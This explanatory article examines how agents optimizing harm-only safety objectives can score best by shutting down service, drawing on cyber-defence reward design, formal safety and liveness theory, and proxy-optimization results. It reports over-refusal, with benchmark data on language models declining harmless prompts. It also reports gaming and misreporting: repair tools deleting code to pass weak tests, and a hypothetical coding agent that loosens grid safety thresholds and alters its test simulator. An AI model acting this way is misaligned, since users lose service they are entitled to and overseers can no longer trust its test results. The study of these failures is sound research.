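# Shutdown as a solution to safety objectives, and reward designs that penalize loss of service

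## Safety objectives, service and availability

A safety objective is a score that counts only harms, such as network breaches, collisions or fires. An agent that pursues one can often get the best possible score by switching off whatever it is supposed to protect. Nyberg and Johnson (2023) discuss this problem in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, which describes a game between two programs. An attacker moves through a simulated network towards a set of targets, called flags, and a defender tries to stop it by enabling defences, each of which closes off part of the network. The defender loses points for every flag the attacker takes. Nyberg and Johnson point out that if this were the whole score, the defender could cut off access to the entire system at the start. This would stop the attacker, but ordinary users would lose access too. Nyberg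 and Johnson reached this point by reasoning about the score, not by experiment, and they give it as their reason for adding a penalty for every active defence.

The protected system is the network, plant, vehicle or program that the agent is meant to keep safe. In this game, it is the network. Its service is what it delivers to its users when it works. A shutdown policy switches the protected system off and keeps it off.

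### How a learning agent gets its objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, for instance which hosts (computers on the network) an attacker controls.
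- A is the set of actions, such as scanning a host, restoring it or taking it offline.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the set of rewards, the numbers that the agent receives step by step.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A network defender seldom sees the full state. When it sees only alerts, some of them false, the model is a partially observable MDP.

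A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 2 counts in full at the next step and as 1.62 two steps after that. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, so an outcome that does not affect the reward has no influence on which policy is best. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scoring for network defence, with −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening.

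Nyberg and Johnson's reward has two terms, both negative:

reward at step t = −(defences in force at t) − k × (flags taken at t)

The best possible total is therefore zero. The penalty for a flag, k, is one and a half times the number of steps the attacker would need to compromise everything in the network. A defender could score zero by cutting everyone off if the first term were missing, or by doing nothing if the second were missing. Even with both terms, the balance depends on how long the game runs, because a defence is penalized at every step while a flag is penalized only once. An episode also ends as soon as the attacker can reach nothing further, so a defender that closes every path stops the penalty for downtime, although on a real network the downtime would continue.

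A reward is a quantity to maximize, and a cost is one to keep low. The difference is only a minus sign when there is a single quantity, but a designer with two can either add them up, which requires deciding how many hours offline are as bad as a stolen file, or keep the cost separate and set a limit on it. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) added them up in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. An outside party rated the machines in their 37-machine test network from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The defender is penalized by a machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings at every step while the attacker holds it, and by its availability rating while it is powered off. Blocking a machine's traffic to other parts of the network carries half the availability penalty. They note that the problem would be trivial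 without some cost on the defender's actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a similar penalty in another simulator, where unplugging a host from the network carries a negative reward for the disruption.

### Safety and liveness

Since the 1970s, computer science has had a vocabulary for what the flags-only score leaves out. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving a program correct when several processes run at once means proving two essentially different types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually stops. "Safety" in this sense covers any prohibition, including those that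 are harmless to break, such as a rule against serving requests out of order.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. If an execution violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. For example, "No attacker ever controls the payroll server" is a safety property, while "Every request is eventually answered", which they call guaranteed service, is a liveness property.

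They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The usual goal of network defence, as Hicks and colleagues describe it, combines the two: the system should keep meeting its users' demands while its hosts remain uncompromised. A score that counts compromised hosts doesn't measure whether the system meets those demands.

A system that never does anything trivially satisfies many safety properties. Lamport's tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* uses the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that only one process at a time may run a protected part of its code, called its critical section. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section obeys this rule, but it is useless because processes that need to run that code never can.

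A system that does nothing obeys any prohibition that neither inaction nor the passage of time can break, such as a rule against leaking data from a server. Many of the harms that safety objectives count fall under such prohibitions. The newsletter Computer Things goes a little too far in saying that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and deadlocked processes do nothing because each is waiting for another. Deadlines are another exception. As Lamport points out, the claim that something happens within a billion years is a safety property, because a finite stretch of execution is enough to show that it did not happen. A server that must answer within one second therefore violates a safety property by being off.

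### Availability

Liveness on its own is a weak requirement, because a server that stays down for a year and then works through its backlog still meets it. Users care about something closer to availability, which is the share of time, or of requests, for which the system delivers its service correctly. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows just under nine hours of downtime a year.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as "readiness for correct service". It defines security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information, integrity is the absence of unauthorized alteration, and availability, in the context of security, is readiness for authorized actions. One definition of availability in the glossary of NIST,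 the US standards agency, is "timely, reliable access to data and information services for authorized users". A server that is switched off discloses nothing and nobody can alter it over the network, so it does well on confidentiality and integrity, but it has no availability. Scoring a defender only on breaches therefore leaves out one of the three attributes of security.

A loss of service affects users the same way whoever causes it. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, a record of definitions from a US federal standard, defines loss of availability as a disruption of access or use, with no exemption for disruption by the defender. But measurements can easily leave out losses the defender causes. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service outage, which follows from a failure, from a service shutdown, which is an intentional halt by an authorized entity. An agent authorized to power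 machines off produces shutdowns in this sense, and a statistic that counts only failures would miss all of them. Simulations can also leave out these losses. Hicks and colleagues warn that, without simulated users, a defending agent may learn policies that defend successfully but badly disrupt normal traffic.

### Safe states

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without doing harm. For a train, this is usually standing still with the brakes on, and for a factory press, it is being stopped with the power cut. Where such a state exists, designers can make it the response to almost any fault, and a shutdown policy is safe however much service is lost.

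Some systems cannot be made safe by shutting them down. An aircraft in flight must keep flying until it lands, and a ventilator that stops endangers a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fail-halt systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, from fail-safe systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. An engine controller that stops producing output in flight may be fail-halt, but it is not fail-safe.

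Real shutdowns differ in the same way from the halting of programs in theory. According to Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, a run satisfies a safety property exactly when every version of that run halted early also satisfies it. In this theory, stopping a system that has been safe so far therefore keeps it safe. But halting here means that the last state repeats forever and no variable changes, whereas an aircraft's altitude can still change after its engines are cut.

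### Switching off and doing nothing

In the safety proofs, an idle system corresponds to a protected system that the agent has switched off. An idle agent, by contrast, follows a do-nothing policy, which never intervenes and so leaves a running system running. Doing nothing is dangerous when an intruder is copying customer records from a server, because cutting the power would stop the copying. But when a ventilator is working properly, doing nothing is safe and switching it off may kill the patient.

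In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) describes software that would defend vehicles and other machines without human help. Attackers can seize control of fast-moving cars and planes in flight, where waiting for a human response team could be fatal. But the software could also break the computer it is defending. Kott argues that the risk of harm from the software's actions must be balanced against the losses if it does not act.

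Nyberg and colleagues measured the penalties from the two kinds of error on their test network. The defenders could power off machines or block their traffic, and one baseline did nothing. The figures below are average penalties per two-hour episode, with simulated users at work and an attacker set to take the fastest route to the payroll machine.

| Defender | Cost of breaches | Cost of defence | Total |
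|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing policy | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Learned policy, trained with faulty alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Fixed rule, acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned policy, trained without faulty alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

Ranking the defenders by breaches alone exactly reverses the table's order. Some of the gaps are small, and only three people served as human defenders against this attacker, but for the defender at the bottom of the table, defence cost more than eight times as much as the remaining breaches. The do-nothing policy ranked first because this attacker left most valuable machines alone. Against an attacker that moved more widely, its cost rose to 10,875, compared with 2,875 for the human operators (two people in this test).

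Hosts that are taken offline also tend to stay offline. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation*, isolating a host doesn't remove an attacker's foothold on it, and the attack can resume as soon as the host rejoins the network unless the defender has removed the foothold first. An agent that can isolate hosts but not clean them therefore has a reason to leave them isolated.

### The problem and three remedies

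A shutdown failure occurs when an agent meets a safety objective by ending the service, although another available policy would have served the designer's purpose better. Shutting down is sometimes right, as it may be with the stolen customer records, so ending the service is not a failure in itself. The failure can occur even with a single server that is either on, at some risk of breach, or off, with no service. The designer has to find a way to get the agent to keep the service running when it should run, and to determine whether a method that works in one environment still works in another.

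There are three main remedies. An availability penalty is a reward term that penalizes the agent for lost service. An impact regularizer penalizes the agent for how much it changes the world, or what anyone could achieve in it, relative to a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves the reward unchanged and requires the agent to maximize it while keeping one or more expected costs, which may include lost service, under set limits.

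## Why shutting a system down can satisfy a safety objective

The outcome that Nyberg and Johnson foresaw, a defender that cuts everyone off, follows from four premises:

1. The score counts only harms.
2. Harms arise only while the protected system runs.
3. The agent can switch the system off.
4. Switching off costs nothing in the score.

A score that only subtracts points for harms can never rise above zero. A system that is off from the start causes no harm, and switching it off incurs no penalty, so the shutdown policy scores zero, the highest possible score. This holds for any discount factor, length of run or size of penalty.

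However, if an operator can run the system with no risk, running it also scores zero, so the objective favors neither choice. Shutdown scores better than running only when running always carries some risk, as it usually does for a computer on a network.

The argument is also about the best policy, which an agent may not find. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that when a task description is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. But switching off is often a single action, so even a weak learner may come across it.

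### Which premise each remedy denies

The premise that harms arise only while the system runs depends mostly on the system, and it is false for an aircraft in flight. The designer controls the other three premises by writing the score and choosing which actions the agent can take, and the remedies apply to those three.

| Remedy | Premise it denies | How |
|---|---|---|
| Availability penalty | Switching off costs nothing in the score | The agent loses points for lost service |
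| Impact regularizer | Switching off costs nothing in the score | The agent loses points for departing from a baseline in which the system runs |
| CMDP that maximizes service under a limit on breaches | The score counts only harms | Service is now the reward |
| CMDP that minimizes breaches under a limit on lost service | The agent can switch the system off | The switch still works, but a policy that keeps the system off exceeds the limit |
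| Removing the off switch | The agent can switch the system off | The agent has no such action |

An impact regularizer, which penalizes deviation from a baseline, discourages shutdown only if the baseline is a running system. If the baseline is a system that is already off, leaving it off incurs no penalty.

Removing the off switch is the simplest remedy, but it also prevents the agent from stopping the system in an emergency. The agent's other actions may also combine to have the same effect as a shutdown. For example, the defender in Nyberg and Johnson's game has no off switch, but it can shut off access by enabling one defence after another. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove the defences.

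### The example server

An example with one server shows the problem. At each step, the agent chooses whether the server is on or off. A server that is on delivers 1 unit of service and has a 0.05 chance of a breach, which carries a penalty of 10. A server that is off delivers no service and has no breaches. The server stops or starts within the step, and a breach in one step does not affect the next.

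| Choice | Service per step | Expected breach cost per step | Score under the safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that keeps the server on for a fraction p of the time scores −0.5p per step on average, so its score is highest when the server is always off. Over 100 steps, staying on scores −50 on average and staying off scores 0. Staying off still scores higher when breaches are rarer. With a breach chance of one in a million, for example, staying on would score −0.00001 per step on average.

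A learner may take a while to discover that shutting down can satisfy a safety objective. If each step independently carries a 5 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of no breach in 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An agent that encounters no breach in those steps has no evidence against staying on.

The score omits the value of service, which matters to the designer. If v is the value of one unit of service, measured on the same scale as the cost of a breach, then a step with the system on is worth v − 0.5 to the designer and a step with it off is worth 0. With v = 1, the designer loses 0.5 per step under the shutdown policy compared with leaving the system on.

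### What happens to attributes left out of an objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions of this kind in a general model. The model describes the world by a list of attributes that a human values, such as revenue or the well-being of a community. The human's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

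They proved that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so that state did not maximize it.

In the server example, the objective omits service, and each unit of service the agent gives up lowers expected breaches by 0.5. The agent can keep making this trade until no service is left.

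The result assumes that the proxy never changes, that the robot optimizes it fully, and that there is no uncertainty. It also assumes that giving up any attribute frees resources for the others. This last assumption fails if the server can run without risk, because giving up service would then gain nothing.

An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that such a state may even be optimal. Their second theorem covers unlimited loss, where optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility to or below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They proved that this holds exactly when, for every utility level, the states that fit the budget and reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the budget or is worse than the chosen level.

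Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The designer's utility rises at first and then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. In their calculations, using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ended in a loss of utility.

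Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the unlimited loss depends on floors that may not be so low in practice, and that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The example server supports his objection. Its service cannot fall below zero, so the designer loses at most the value of the service when it shuts down.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, under which optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. A server that starts on meets this condition if a unit of service is worth more than 0.5. If the server starts off, the condition fails because service is already at its floor, and keeping the server off misses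 a chance to improve things but doesn't make them worse.

Adding the missing attribute to the score may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that values everything the human values but makes trade-offs at different rates. They proved that, when the attributes are bounded, some objective of this kind is maximized by the state that humans value least on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant agent that values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

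The same can happen with the server. If the score awards 0.2 for each unit of service, staying on scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the agent still switches off. Cross and colleagues proved that such objectives exist but left open how likely a designer is to end up with one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so a server that starts on would have to stay on. With a suitably chosen proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has listed, which is the problem impact regularizers try to get around.

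### Reference values for bad performance

How bad a shutdown looks depends on the comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, discuss four reference values:

- The best-case value is what an agent would achieve if it knew both the environment and the designer's preferences.
- The worst-case value is what an equally knowledgeable agent would achieve if it tried to do as badly as possible.
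- The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it is the one with the shortest description as a computer program.

They argue against using the best case alone, because an agent can fall short of it and still be an improvement on having no agent. The worst case is also a poor guide, since the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a by-product of some other goal, not a malicious one. They call performance below the baseline value detrimental, and they measure how catastrophic it is on a scale from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

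V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

Suppose the example server runs when there is no agent, and v = 1. The baseline value is then 0.5 per step. A shutdown is worth 0, so it is detrimental. It is also the worst case, so the safety-only agent does exactly what a malicious agent would do. The two agents match partly because the server offers so few choices. On a real network, a malicious agent could instead hand the passwords to an attacker.

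The orthogonal value does not help with such a small example, because "always on" and "always off" are about equally simple to describe. Marklund and colleagues have richer environments in mind, such as a city in the game Minecraft, where a random arrangement of blocks would contain almost none of what the players had built. Shutting down a company's network leaves its machines and data intact, but they are of little use if the network never comes back.

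A shutdown failure, by contrast, depends on the best available policy, so an agent can improve on the baseline and still fail. Suppose an attack raises the server's breach chance to 0.3. Leaving the server on is worth 1 − 3 = −2 per step, and switching it off is worth 0. A third option is to serve only known customers, which delivers 0.4 units of service with a breach chance of 0.01 and is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Shutting down is much better than having no agent, but it is still a mild shutdown failure.

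Neth defines a measure for each comparison. Actual proxy loss is the value of the status quo minus the value of the outcome, and ideal proxy loss is the best achievable value minus the value of the outcome. Here, actual proxy loss is −2 per step and ideal proxy loss is 0.3 per step. Actual proxy loss is negative because the shutdown was better than leaving the server alone.

### Borderline cases

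Shutdown failure is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

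A shutdown counts as a failure only if it ends the service and a better policy was available. Both conditions can be hard to judge.

The British retailer Co-op took its computer services offline during a cyber attack in 2025. According to the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, hackers who claimed responsibility said they had tried to infect the company with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In *UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because ‘They Yanked Their Own Plug,’ Hackers Say*, Jackson (2025) reports that they complained that the stop had kept the ransomware out, though it had hurt sales and logistics. Co-op recovered faster than Marks & Spencer, which the same hackers also claimed to have attacked a few days earlier. The evidence is limited because it rests on the word of criminals and a comparison of two different attacks. If the account is right, though,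 the stop was not a failure, because Co-op gave up some service to save more of it later.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is a harder case. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the company had proactively shut down its systems. JLR had found no evidence of stolen customer data at that stage, but production and retail were severely disrupted. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that UK production stopped for five weeks and that the incident affected about 5,000 businesses and cost the country an estimated £1.9 billion. That estimate covers both the attack and the shutdown, so it does not show whether a shorter or partial stop would have been better.

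The fairest way to judge a shutdown is by what the agent could have known at the time. Otherwise, every precaution against an attack that never came would count as a failure.

A delivery robot that stands still has stopped making deliveries, even though nothing has been switched off. Unlike a server, a robot stops working when its controller does nothing, so inaction has the same effect as shutting down. If the robot had a safe route but stayed put to avoid any chance of a collision, this is a shutdown failure. If it could not find a safe route, staying put may have been right, and the problem lies in its sensors or planning. A pause of a few seconds only lowers its availability.

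A program that pauses Tetris forever just before it would lose avoids losing, but it also stops playing. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If every possible move loses and only the current game matters, the program gives up nothing by pausing. If the designer wanted a program that keeps playing, it would be better to lose and start a new game.

The example server can restart at any step without penalty. Under the safety objective, the agent never restarts it, because each step on would carry a penalty of 0.5. The outage is still a shutdown failure because it is never reversed, even though it could be. Whether an outage counts as a shutdown failure depends on whether the policy includes a condition for restarting. JLR was already working to restore its systems when it announced the shutdown, while the safety-only agent has no reason to restart the server.

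### When shutdown is the right answer

Shutting down the example server gives the designer what they asked for, which is no breaches, and it is the right choice whenever a unit of service is worth less than 0.5. A forgotten test server with no users, for example, should be off. But the safety score is the same whether the service is worthless or vital, so the designer needs other information to determine whether shutdown is right.

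The designer only needs to know whether the service is worth more than the expected cost of breaches, not its exact value. If the chance of a breach could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.2, the expected cost is between 0.2 and 2 per step. A service worth 3 should stay on. For a service worth 1, the answer is unclear, and a better estimate of the risk would help more than a better estimate of the value.

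A single value per unit of lost service can also mislead. An office can catch up on an hour of missed payroll processing overnight, but nobody can go back and answer a missed emergency call. Long outages may also do more harm per hour than short ones, as the disruption spreads to suppliers and customers.

The choice also depends on the designer's attitude to risk. With v = 1, the worst outcome of a step with the system on is a breach, which leaves the designer with 1 − 10 = −9. A designer who looks only at the worst case would switch the system off, even though leaving it on is better on average. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar result in a version of their model where a human can turn the robot off. If the human plans for the worst possible robot, the best choice is to turn it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

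Shutting down is sometimes right even for a designer who cares only about service, because breaches can cause outages. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder will take the server down for 100 steps, and the operator can prevent this by stopping the server for 5 steps to remove the intruder. Stopping the server loses 5 steps of service, while leaving it running loses 20 on average.

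Counting only outages can therefore cause the opposite problem, where a system keeps running when it should shut down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, and the grid is left at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

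The same paper argues that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, and that the difficulty is the number of failures nobody has thought of. Shutdown is one of the easier failures to foresee, as Nyberg and Johnson showed, but it is harder to decide how much the lost service should count.

Neth compares the cost of finding and pursuing the true objective with the ideal proxy loss, and concludes that the cost is worth paying if it is no greater than that loss. Suppose the designer of the example server thinks a unit of service is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Over 100 steps, staying on would either lose 50 or gain 50, which averages to zero, the same as switching off. A designer who knew the true value could switch the server off if it was 0 and leave it on if it was 1, for an average gain of 25, so it is worth paying up to 25 units to find out.

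## Cases from learning agents, program repair and language models

Designers of network defence agents have mostly foreseen shutdown and penalized it before training began, as Nyberg and Johnson did. Their field therefore has more warnings about agents cutting everyone off than records of it happening. Observed cases come mainly from a program that plays video games, tools that repair software, language models that decline requests, and agents with access to live systems. Few of these had a safety objective in the strict sense, but their scores or instructions often had the same gap, because ending the service removed a loss and carried no penalty.

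### A game player that paused

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built two programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, an old home console. The first, learnfun, takes a recording of a person playing, searches the console's 2,048 bytes of main memory for values that rise as the person makes progress, and uses those values as the score. The second, playfun, looks for button presses that raise the score. It can save and restore the state of the game, so at each point it tries about 40 short sequences of presses, plays each forward into a range of possible futures, and keeps the most promising sequence.

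In Tetris, falling pieces pile up, completed rows vanish, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Placing a piece earns a few points, which playfun probably counted as progress. It stacked pieces without packing them together and never completed a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Murphy had not planned the behaviour he observed, and nobody had programmed playfun to avoid losing. It could pause only because the person in the recording had pressed the start button, which also pauses the game, to get through the menus. Murphy's comments on another game, Bubble Bobble, suggest that pausing scored well because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused. A paused game therefore probably registers as slight progress.

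Pausing helped playfun in Bubble Bobble. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 16 seconds of play, while it searched one set of possible futures after another. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris it never resumed, presumably because every continuation the search found was worse than staying paused.

Murphy disliked the pauses but was reluctant to ban the start button, which would have been equivalent to removing the off switch. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could wait for a better future without pausing the game.

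### Program repair by deletion

Automatic program repair provides the best early measurement of how often a search ends by removing functionality. A common method, called generate-and-validate, starts with a test suite (a set of inputs with known correct outputs) and a program that fails at least one of the tests. The tool tries one change after another and accepts a patch when the program passes every test. It can therefore delete a feature without lowering its score if no test exercises that feature. Such a feature is an omitted attribute of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

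In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the output of three program repair tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. The benchmark was 105 defects in open-source software such as PHP, Python and gzip. Earlier papers had reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, AE repaired 54, and RSRepair repaired all 24 that its developers tried.

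Many of these patches failed the tests once Qi and colleagues ran them properly. The original test runs could make a program that stopped early look repaired. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, not its output. For PHP, the test script itself ran on the patched copy of PHP, and a crash could count as a pass.

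Qi and colleagues then studied the 181 patches that did pass. They counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block of code, or as inserting one command that leaves a function or ends the program. They found that 163 of the patches (90 per cent) were deletions.

To find out what deletion alone could achieve, they built a fourth tool, Kali, which can do little else. It removes a statement, forces a branch to always go the same way, or makes a function return early.

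| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | – |
| Patches that pass all tests | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
| Passing patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | All, by design |
| Defects with a passing patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

RSRepair's counts are low partly because its developers tried fewer defects. Even so, a tool that only removes functionality did at least as well as tools that could in principle write more elaborate repairs. The removal-only tool usually found its patches within tens of minutes, from fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect.

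For one of the libtiff defects, such a patch reopened a known security hole through which a remote attacker could run code on the user's machine. The library contained a check against integer overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The check was faulty and sometimes rejected valid input. The test suite included an example of this error, but no case where the check needed to reject input, so every test passed after the tools removed the check. Other patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files and PHP unable to carry out a standard operation on arrays.

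These patches resemble shutdown failures on a small scale, because the tool could always have done better by leaving the program alone. A version of gzip that mishandles one case is more useful than one that cannot decompress files. But deletion was sometimes right, since for two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developers' own patch also only deleted a conditional statement.

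Qi and colleagues also tested whether better tests would solve the problem. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had failed. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

Stronger tests thus eliminated the bad deletions but produced no repairs. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg either could not express a correct patch or could not find one. The evidence favours the first explanation for many of the defects. SPR, a later tool, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have expressed only three of those patches. Any remedy that works through the score has the same limit, so penalizing lost service can motivate an agent to keep a server on without making it able to keep the server safe.

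Qi and colleagues expect fewer deletions to pass when the tests cover more of the code around a defect. They argue that thin test suites can be good enough for human programmers, who know what a program is for and want to preserve that function. A search program has only the tests to guide it. One system they discuss, ClearView, had more information because it observed a program during normal use. It learned which conditions usually held and restored them when an attack broke them. In a trial on ten security holes in Firefox, its patches closed nine, and the patched browser still displayed all 57 ordinary web pages that the testers tried.

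### Patches written by language models

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found little sign that a language model fixed security holes by deleting functionality. Al-Maamari asked a version of Google's Gemini Flash to repair 64 security holes in Java programs. The model wrote five patches for each hole, and 319 of the 320 were usable. Al-Maamari checked whether each patch compiled, whether a known exploit still worked, and whether the program still passed its developers' tests.

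The security score was 0 if the exploit still worked. If the patch blocked it, the score was 1, minus a deduction for any warnings, old or new, that a code scanner gave on the patched code. The functionality score was the number of tests the patch passed divided by the number the human-written repair passed. Mean scores were 0.251 for security and 0.832 for functionality, the reverse of the pattern that would be expected if the model had been deleting functions to remove vulnerabilities. Al-Maamari classed only four patches as removing too much functionality, and only one patch blocked the exploit but broke other tests.

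The two scores had a weak positive correlation (0.267), whereas a trade-off between them would have produced a negative one. About a quarter of the patches were fully correct, so the model could sometimes fix a vulnerability and keep the program working. Most failures came from choosing the wrong way to fix the vulnerability.

Gemini's results probably differ from GenProg's partly because the two produced patches differently. GenProg tried candidates until one passed the tests, so its search favored patches that exploited gaps in the tests. Gemini wrote each patch in a single attempt and received no test results. It was also instructed to preserve all original functionality, which made maintaining service part of its objective. The study therefore provides little evidence about a language model that trains or retries against an exploit test alone.

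One class of security hole showed a pattern closer to deletion. Some programs that read XML files let a document pull in outside files, and a common repair is to switch that feature off. For these holes, 40 per cent of patches succeeded, well above the overall rate, but functionality averaged only 0.631.

Some evaluations could not have detected the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) tested 14 language models on 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants of them. They counted a patch as successful if it compiled and passed the exploit tests, and did not require it to pass the program's other tests. One of the vulnerabilities let an attacker trap a program in an endless loop. If the exploit test checks only that the loop ends, a patch that makes the function return immediately would pass even if the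 function no longer did its job. Garg and Degiovanni did not report any such patches, but their scoring did not penalize lost functionality.

### Refusal

A language model scored only on harmful answers can earn the highest possible score by refusing every request, even though it then helps no one. Switching off the example server earns the highest score for the same reason. Each refusal denies service for one request, so the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses directly measures lost availability.

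Developers foresaw this problem, and it has occurred. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with publicly available weights. The table gives results for five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
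| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon would rank first if the models were scored on harm alone, although it refused about twelve times as many harmless prompts as Qwen. Llama refused far more often than Qwen and also gave more unsafe answers, so its extra refusals did not make it safer on this test. In one of them, Llama declined to help a user create a website for debatable content that would focus on freedom of speech.

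A model that refused every prompt would never give an unsafe answer, but a model that refuses often still can. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the toxic ones unsafely. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with high refusal rates react to risky-looking words and not to what the user wants. The other language models that graded the answers agreed closely about refusals but much less about harm, so the refusal rates are more reliable than the rates of unsafe answers.

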